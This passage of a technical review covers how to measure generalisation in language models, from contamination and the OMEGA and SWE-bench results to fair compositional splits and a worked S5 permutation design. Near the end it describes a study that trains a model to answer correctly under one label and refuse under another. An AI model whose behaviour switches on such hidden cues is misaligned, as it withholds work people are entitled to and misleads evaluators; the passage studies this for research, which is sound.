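| Trained on | Level 1 problems | Level 5 problems | Average over five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 95.5% | 52.0% | 77.6% |
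| Level 1 | 97.0% | 52.0% | 78.6% |
| Level 3 | 95.5% | 56.5% | 79.8% |
| Level 5 | 94.5% | 64.0% | 80.1% |

The averages differ by only 1.5 points, but on the hardest problems the level 5 specialist beat the mean of the other four by 9.1 points, a difference that stratified accuracy would show.

However, the level 5 specialist had trained on those problems. On new level 5 problems, a related set of specialists showed a lead of only 1.9 points, and the level 4 specialist did best. Each level apparently had just 40 questions, so neither difference means much. The drop from 9.1 to 1.9 points also suggests that reinforcement learning leaves some memory of hard training problems, which is slight evidence against the alternative reading of the Oracle Performance Gap.

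In a test of distance, Chen and colleagues used embeddings to pick 2,000 closely related mathematics problems for training. They sorted about 43,000 others into five bins by their distance from this core, and tested 80 problems from each. The gain over the untrained 7-billion-parameter model shrank from bin to bin:

- Nearest bin: +7.25 points
- Second: +6.5
- Third: +5
- Fourth: +1.25
- Farthest: −2.5

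They take the last figure as evidence that narrow training can do harm, but 2.5% of 80 problems is only two problems. If the two models disagreed on a fifth of the problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, so a loss this small could easily be due to chance. The steady decline, which the smaller model also showed, is better evidence. The size of the effect is still uncertain, since the preprint reported +17.5 points for the nearest bin and +0.75 for the second.

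### Harder problems, combinations and new strategies

Embeddings measure whether two problems are about similar things, which may have little to do with whether they require the same skill. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead built matched sets of training and test problems from 40 templates, so they knew which skill each problem required. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time, then tested it in three ways.

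To test harder problems of the same type, they trained on difficulty levels 1 and 2 and tested on level 3. Accuracy on logic puzzles rose by 61 points at the training levels and by 53 at level 3. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the training levels and by 8 at level 3. For greatest common divisors, accuracy at level 3 rose only from 6% to 10%. At level 5 it stayed at 3%, even when training included levels 1 to 4.

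For combinations, the model was trained on two skills separately and then tested on problems that needed both. For example, it might be trained to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the roots of a polynomial, then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training raised accuracy on one of the single skills, rotating polygons, by nearly 70 points. It helped little or not at all on most combinations, though accuracy rose by 7.5 and 15 points on two pairs of closely related skills. Kong and colleagues likewise found that training on functions in isolation helped little on problems that combined them.

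The last test used problems that resemble the training problems but need a different strategy. In training, the model could count the words formed from a few letters by listing cases. In the test, the number of letters was a variable n, so the model had to count all sequences and subtract the invalid ones. Accuracy on such problems stayed near zero in most settings. On one set, about the rank of a matrix, the model had scored 70% before this training. Training raised its score on the familiar type by 56 points and lowered its score on the new type by 30 points.

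The matching controls only the last stage of training. Some of the "new" strategies may well have been in the pretraining data, as that 70% suggests. The results therefore show the effect of training on 1,000 further problems, not how the model handles strategies it has never seen.

Sun and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini), which write out long solutions before answering. All four had nearly perfect accuracy on the easiest problems, but it fell towards zero as difficulty rose. As matrix rank problems got harder, explicit calculation fell from about 65% of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning to below 40%, and guesses about the answer replaced it. Arithmetic slips were not the main cause of its wrong answers on these problems. A model that stops calculating may still be able to use the method, so a low score may understate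 its ability.

### Trees and graphs with unusual shapes

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the shape of the inputs while keeping the skill the same. One of their tasks is to build a binary search tree, in which each new number moves down from the root, going left when it is smaller than the number it meets and right otherwise. Inserting 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 gives a tree three levels deep, while inserting 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 gives a single chain of five levels. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on trees from one random generator and tested it on trees that were more balanced or more skewed.

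In another task, the model had to connect two numbered points whenever their values differed by more than 30. In the test, the threshold was 10 or 50 instead. If the values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 49% of pairs are connected in training, compared with 81% at a threshold of 10 and 25% at a threshold of 50.

The trained model beat the untrained one on every shape, so the improvement did not depend on the training distribution. The improvement was smaller on skewed trees and sparse graphs. He et al. suggest that skewed trees are harder because the model has more to keep track of. Training helped only modestly when the test also required a new skill, such as working in two dimensions, or presented the tree as a list of patients booking appointments.

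This robustness came from training on whole tasks. Models that practised single operations, such as one insertion, improved little on sequences of operations, while training on sequences also helped with single operations. He and colleagues explain the difference with a bound. If ε is the error rate on single steps in training, then

probability of failing the whole task ≤ C · ε

C is the largest value obtained by dividing the expected number of times a situation occurs in the whole task by its share of the single-step training data. If the situations in a ten-step task have the same shares in training as in the task, C is 10, and an error rate of 1% allows at most 10% failures. But if one situation comes up twice per task and makes up 1% of the training data, C is at least 200, and at the same error rate the bound guarantees nothing. Low single-step error is therefore reassuring only when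 training covers the situations that arise in the middle of a task.

### Changing only the numbers

Researchers can use the Alice in Wonderland problem without access to a model's training data. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has, given how many brothers and sisters she has. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. Changing the numbers leaves the reasoning the same, yet the success rates of leading models of the time varied widely between versions, so testing only one version could have made a model look reliable or hopeless. The comparison cannot show whether a model did well on some numbers because its training data contained similar questions.

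The models trained in these experiments are mostly small, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the larger models date from 2025 or earlier. Their accuracies are therefore a poor guide to the best models of late 2026, but scores can be misleading in the same ways at any model size.

### Current benchmarks and open problems

Contaminated benchmarks are also a problem for larger models. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real bug reports from open-source software and runs automatic tests on its repairs. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs.

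Faulty tests can lower a model's score, while memorized repairs can raise it. Suppose a model can repair 80% of the bugs, the tests wrongly reject a tenth of its correct repairs, and it has memorized accepted repairs for half of the bugs it cannot solve. Its score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, which is close to its true ability only because the two errors nearly cancel. A model with the same ability but no memorized repairs would score 72%. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may be a sign of contamination, because a memorized repair can pass a faulty test that rejects a correct new one.

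Even when a model's training data is unknown, it could not have contained solutions to problems that nobody had solved. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample is very quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

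Neither exact copies nor semantic duplicates can explain these results. The training data could still have contained related techniques, as a human mathematician's education would, so the solutions may combine known methods in a new way. Even that would be far more than the small models in OMEGA managed. The results also rule out any general claim that language models can only reproduce solutions from their training data.

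Open problems are much less useful for measuring how often a model succeeds. Developers choose which problems to try and tend to announce the successes, and nobody can calculate an accuracy without knowing how many attempts failed. The problems are also not a sample from any defined distribution, so readers cannot infer from a solution in geometry how the same model would do on an ordinary set of unseen problems.

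## How to build a fair split

To measure how often a model can do something new, testers need a split where they know exactly what the training data lacks. Only some of these gaps are reasonable to test.

### What makes a split fair

*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger et al., 2019) defines a split as fair if the training data is sufficient for the generalisation the test requires. Without this guarantee, nobody can tell whether a failure is due to the model or to training data from which no model could have learned that generalisation.

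To make the idea exact, they describe a problem as a tree of operations, in which the result of one operation becomes an input to the next. A baseline learner receives the tree and the correct value at every point in it, and stores each operation's inputs and outputs in a lookup table. The split is fair if this learner then gets every test question right, which it will if the training data shows every operation with every input it can receive.

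The smallest example uses sentences about true (T) and false (F). "Not" reverses a value, "same" leaves it unchanged, and the arrow gives F only for T → F.

| Training | Test |
|---|---|
| T → same F | T → not T |
| T → not F | T → same T |
| F → not T | F → not F |
| F → same T | F → same F |

In the training data, "not" and "same" each take both T and F as inputs. The arrow takes all four combinations of T and F, because "not F" counts as T. Half of the sentences therefore determine the values of the other half.

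Geiger and colleagues then built a much larger task, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The baseline learner solved it perfectly, so the training data was sufficient and any errors came from the networks. After 500,000 training examples, four standard networks got between 47% and 54% right, and the best network whose structure copied the tree got 90%. All of them failed when the researchers withheld the intermediate values, but that is weaker evidence about the networks, because the split was then unfair by the same definition.

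Whether a split is fair depends on the baseline learner's assumptions. This baseline has the tree built in, but it does not assume that two tables describe the same operation. Every test would be unfair to a learner with no assumptions, because any unseen question could have any answer, while a learner with the rules for composing permutations built in would need no training data.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) argue in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that the criterion is too strict. They note that Geiger and colleagues call it a sufficient condition in one place and a minimal requirement in another. Their main evidence comes from COGS, a benchmark in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. In the training data, phrases such as "a cat on a mat" appear only as objects, but one test uses them as subjects. That test is unfair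 by the lookup standard because the table for subjects has no entry for such phrases.

A small transformer got 1.7% of these test sentences right. Moisio and colleagues then added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, such as "a big dog" and "a mouse that walked", as both subjects and objects. Accuracy rose to 69% with natural phrases and to 92% when they also added two artificial kinds. The training data still had no phrase like "a cat on a mat" as a subject. Adding 60% more sentences of the original kinds instead left accuracy at about 2%.

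So the lookup criterion is sufficient for a fair test but not necessary. The model could use the added phrases as evidence that anything that can be an object can also be a subject. Taken strictly, the criterion would also mean that every failure of a direct model is the fault of an unfair test, because a direct model never receives intermediate values. Yet the direct model that Wang and colleagues trained on power-law data learned S5 from final answers alone. A practical solution is to publish the score with the assumption under which the test is fair, for example: "The training data determines every test answer for a learner that assumes each symbol means the same in every position."

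### Atoms and compounds

A split can be fair but trivial, as when the training data contains every possible question. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli et al., 2019) therefore proposes distribution-based compositionality assessment, which measures how much new combining a test requires. Atoms are the basic rules or parts from which a generator builds its examples, and compounds are combinations of atoms. If the training data contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a test could ask "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which have the same atoms in new compounds.

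The measure compares the share p of each atom or compound in training with its share q in the test:

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

The sum is known as the Chernoff coefficient. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms, which treats training and test alike. For compounds they set it to 0.1, so that it matters much more whether training contains a compound at all than how often. With just two items, the difference looks like this:

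| Shares in training | Shares in test | D with α = 0.5 | D with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 10% and 90% | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 100% and 0% | 10% and 90% | 0.68 | 0.87 |

"Measuring Compositional Generalization" keeps atom divergence at or below 0.02 and makes compound divergence as high as possible. A program builds the split step by step, choosing examples that keep both divergences close to their targets.

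They tried this on 239,357 questions, mostly about films, that a model had to turn into database queries. The average accuracies over five runs were:

| Network | Random split | Maximum compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% |

These were small networks trained from scratch in 2019, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Across many splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for only 11% to 22%. Length still shifted in the three splits with maximum divergence, where training queries were on average 16% to 27% shorter than test queries.

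Other researchers have used the same concepts to choose training data. In *Finding needles in a haystack*, Oren, Herzig and Berant (2021) selected synthetic questions to train a model that writes database queries. One of their methods was to make the mix of atoms and compounds as varied as possible. Training on 5,000 examples chosen for varied structure raised accuracy on new structures from 20% to over 40%, while a million randomly chosen examples raised it only to 38%.

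Moisio and colleagues tested compound divergence on over a hundred versions of SCAN, a benchmark of commands such as "walk twice". The versions had the same test set but differed in how varied their training data was. Accuracy rose with compound divergence, whereas Keysers and colleagues had found that it fell. Moisio and colleagues conclude that the measure is too vague to serve as a general method.

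Adding variety to the training set can raise the compound divergence, D, without making any test question more novel. Suppose training and test have identical compound distributions, and someone adds new verbs to the training set until nine-tenths of its compounds contain words that the test never uses. Each test compound's share of the training set falls to a tenth of what it was, and D rises from 0 to 1 − 0.1^0.1 ≈ 0.21, even though the added verbs may well help the model. D is therefore safest for comparing test sets that share a training set. It also helps to report the share of test compounds that are missing from training, because adding variety to the training set cannot increase it.

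### The procedure

These steps draw on the experiments in the earlier sections as well as on the two definitions above.

1. State the claim, including the range of problems and whether the model answers directly or step by step.
2. List the skills and every role each can have, such as its position and its neighbours.
3. Choose what to hold out. Change one kind of role at a time, or a failure will have several possible causes.
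4. Check coverage. Everything else in the test should occur in training, which measures such as the KL divergences for positions and pairs can confirm.
5. Group equivalent items before splitting and keep each group on one side, using a low threshold for partial matches. Oren and colleagues, for example, treat "how many people are there" and "how many hotels are there" as one structure.
6. Fix the test mixture before training any model. Keysers and colleagues advise choosing settings such as the learning rate on a random split, because tuning on the hard split leaks information about it.
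7. Train on at least two mixtures with the same held-out items.
8. Report stratified accuracy, with confidence intervals and the result for every random seed.
9. Disclose any priming, meaning examples from the held-out range that entered training, and how often the model saw them.

Random seeds usually get too little attention. With 10,000 test questions, the random choice of questions moves a score by at most about one percentage point either way, but changing the seed can make a whole training run succeed or fail. In one of the COGS experiments by Moisio and colleagues, accuracy averaged 55% with a standard deviation of 18 points over 12 seeds. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) reports that S5 was more sensitive to the seed than two other tasks, even for models that wrote out their steps.

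If all five of five runs succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate is 48% to 100%. Yildirim reported 8 successes in 10 runs for two network designs on the S5 table, which gives an interval of 44% to 97%. Ten runs per mixture is therefore a sensible minimum when each run either succeeds or fails completely.

### A split for four-step S5

Suppose we want to test whether a small direct model can compose any four permutations from S5, even when two of them never appeared next to each other in training. The skills are the 120 permutations, and the split should change which ones appear next to each other.

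To choose the held-out pairs, arrange the 120 permutations around a circle in random order. For each one, hold out the next 12 clockwise as right-hand partners. Each permutation then also loses exactly 12 left-hand partners, the 12 before it on the circle. Picking a tenth of all pairs at random would be less even, leaving some permutations with about 5 missing partners and others with about 20.

Any sequence without a held-out pair can go into training:

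- All sequences of four: 120⁴ = 207,360,000
- Without a held-out pair: 120 × 108³ = 151,165,440, or 72.9%
- With at least one held-out pair: 56,194,560, or 27.1%

Each permutation appears in each position in exactly 108³ = 1,259,712 of the possible training sequences. Permutations are spread just as evenly across positions in the sequences with held-out pairs, which differ only in which permutations are adjacent. The KL measure is therefore zero for positions and infinite for pairs.

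The test items differ in how much is new. If only neighbouring pairs count as compounds, the atom divergence is zero throughout and the compound divergence is:

| Held-out pairs in the sequence | Number of sequences | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,388,480 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5,598,720 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 207,360 | 1.00 |

A uniform draw of 10,000 test items would contain only about 37 of the last kind, so it is better to draw a separate sample from each row.

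The next check is whether the training data determines the answers for a learner that works from left to right. If the pair a, b is held out, no training sequence starts with a, b. But many start with two other permutations whose product is a, followed by b. Any given pairing occurs at the second step in about 10,500 training sequences on average. A learner with one table for all steps can therefore fill in the whole table. The baseline learner of Geiger and colleagues keeps a separate table for each step, so its first table would lack 1,440 entries. The split is fair only for a learner that assumes every step uses the same operation, and this should be stated with the results.

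A fair split can't group sequences by their overall product, because holding out one of the 120 products would remove that answer from training. But test items that contain the identity, e, need a separate score, because a, b, e, c has the same product as a, e, b, c, which may well be in training.

### Two training mixtures and two tests

One model trains on uniform sequences and the other on sequences drawn from a power law with exponent 1.5, with ranks assigned at random and independently of the circle. For both models, the generator discards any sequence that contains a held-out pair. Discarding changes the power-law frequencies somewhat, depending on which common permutations are close together on the circle, so the resulting frequencies should be published. With 51.2 million training sequences, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, even the rarest permitted pair should appear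 about 15 times.

The experimenter then gives both models a uniform test and a power-law test, both made of sequences with held-out pairs. The experimenter also needs a reference test of permitted sequences set aside before training. In the table, "high" could mean above 90% and "low" below 10%, as long as these limits are fixed in advance.

| Uniform training: uniform / power-law test | Power-law training: uniform / power-law test | Likely meaning |
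|---|---|---|
| High / high | High / high | The network learns to compose new neighbours from either mixture |
| Low / low | High / high | Uniform training hides a skill that the network can learn |
| Low / low | Low / high | The power-law model has mastered only common permutations, and its high score is inflated |
| High / high | Low / high | Power-law training has not shown the rare permutations often enough |
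| Low / low | Low / low | No transfer to new neighbours, or no learning at all |
| High / low | Any | The uniform model fails on a few sequences that dominate the power-law test |

The reference test distinguishes between the two explanations in the fifth row. If the models do well on permitted sequences, they have learned to compose, but not with new neighbours. If they also fail on permitted sequences, something other than the held-out pairs is causing the failure.

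The second row is a reasonable guess based on the results of Wang and colleagues. However, any pair could appear in their training data, so their models' high score on uniform questions does not show whether the skill extends to pairs absent from training.

Intermediate scores should be broken down by permutation frequency and by the position of the held-out pair. Many test items share a held-out pair, so their results are not independent, and a confidence interval should resample the 1,440 held-out pairs instead of single questions. Repeating the experiment with two or three other circles would show whether the choice of pairs affected the results.

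### What this split cannot test

Every permutation occurs in every position during training, so a high score does not show that a model could use a permutation in a position where it had never appeared. It also does not show whether the model could handle five or more permutations, larger groups or a different notation. The test uses new sequences of permutations, but the overall functions they produce are all familiar from training.

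For a model that works step by step, the held-out pair is new only at the first step. After that, the model combines the running product with the next permutation, and training covers those pairings. A harder test would apply the circle to the running product and the permutation that follows it. That test also leaves 120 × 108³ training sequences, but the frequencies are exactly uniform only if the held-out pairs are also spread evenly over the products.

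No finite test can establish that a model has learned the rule. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) points out that the model may instead have learned a substitute that agrees with the rule on the test set. The S5 split rules out only those substitutes that rely on familiar neighbours.

### Arithmetic expressions

The same approach can be adapted to expressions such as 23 + 15 × 7 − 42 × 3 by arranging the numbers from 1 to 50 around a circle in random order and holding out the product of any two that are at most two places apart. This holds out each number's products with four others. Because the rule ignores order, 15 × 7 and 7 × 15 always end up on the same side of the split. Longer products that differ only in order, such as 15 × 7 × 3 and 15 × 3 × 7, also need to be kept on the same side.

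If the training data never gives the value of 15 × 7, a model can find it only by knowing how multiplication works. A fairer split would include "15 × 7" in the training data as its own problem and hold it out only from longer expressions. The test then measures whether the model can use a known product inside a longer calculation. The model must still be able to add, because no table of sums could cover all the running totals.

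Order of operations needs its own stratum. If the three operations are equally common, a learner that works strictly from left to right gets an expression right whenever all the multiplications come first:

(16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1) / 81 = 38%

A model could score 38% on uniformly drawn four-operation expressions without ever giving multiplication priority. Researchers should also report accuracy by answer size, because holding out products may change how often large answers occur.

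### Control learners

A split can contain mistakes, so it helps to test it with learners whose results are predictable, including one known to succeed. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) describes a learner that counts which combinations of state, symbol and next state occur in 10,000 training strings of up to 40 symbols, and rules out all others. It was exact on S5 at every tested length, up to 1,000 symbols, while transformers of fixed depth failed even at lengths they had trained on. Such a learner should score 100% on the S5 split, since it uses the same table at every step. A lower score would suggest an error in the data, such as composing permutations in the wrong order.

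That learner needs the intermediate states, which a direct model does not get. A better control for direct models is the same network trained with power-law frequencies and no held-out pairs. If this control fails on the reference test, the problem is in the training setup.

Lookup baselines show how far a learner can get with less general methods. The middle columns of this table cover test items with exactly one held-out pair, and the last column covers all of them, leaving out lucky guesses:

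| Method | Pair in positions 1–2 | Pair in positions 2–3 | Pair in positions 3–4 | All test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls whole training sequences | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0% |
| Multiplies each half, then joins them, with separate tables | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 29.9% |
| Works left to right, with a separate table for each step | Wrong | Right | Right | 63.1% |
| Works left to right, with one table for all steps | Right | Right | Right | 100% |

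A model could therefore score 63% while making mistakes only on unfamiliar opening pairs. Breaking the score down by position would show this, and might also indicate whether the model works from left to right or in blocks.

A third kind of control is a model built to fail in a known way. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues proposed a method for making such models in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (July 2026). They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of the same multiple-choice questions, then fine-tuned a billion-parameter language model to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. After this stage, the model responded like each character about half the time.

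Next they used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The questions were identical, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the zero. The training had selected Alice, who refuses under label B. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and their labels artificial. They offer the method for studying generalisation and stress-testing training, not for checking benchmarks.

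The idea could easily be adapted to check a split. For S5, one could train a model on all sequences but give it wrong answers for every sequence with a held-out pair. If the split is built correctly, the model should then score nearly 100% on the reference test and nearly 0% on the held-out items. If it scored 20% on the held-out items, some test items would probably be in the wrong category.

### Substitutes for pretrained models

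Testers can't hold out a pair from data that a model has already been trained on, so controlled splits don't transfer directly to pretrained models, and testers have to rely on weaker methods. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) describes controlled splits as a poor fit for such models, partly because pretraining has probably covered the simple English that many of these benchmarks use.

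Fresh items are problems written after the model's training data was collected. Using them rules out exact copies in the training data, but the data may still contain semantic duplicates. Recording when each item was written and first published lets others check that it is fresh.

Generated variants require the same reasoning as the original problem but change surface details such as numbers or names. For S5, a program could give each of the 120 permutations a new random word for every test and list the definitions in the prompt. The model could not have memorised products in that notation, though it may have trained on many permutation problems. As with the Alice in Wonderland problem, results should cover many variants.

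Equal task training, described in the previous section, helps compare how well models can learn a task, but not what they can do as released.

A tester can also control the examples in the prompt. In *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models in Natural-to-Formal Language Conversion* (2025), models did worse as more of the test items contained combinations missing from the worked examples. This test compares familiar and unfamiliar combinations, but only relative to the prompt, so the models may have seen the unfamiliar ones in training.

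*Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) avoids splitting the data. It asks a model to write a program that describes the rules behind a data set, and evaluates the program instead of a list of answers. For S5, a short program that composes any two permutations would be much better evidence that the model knows the general rule than any number of correct products. It would not show that the model can follow the rule without running the program, so any claim about the model's direct answers would still require testing them.
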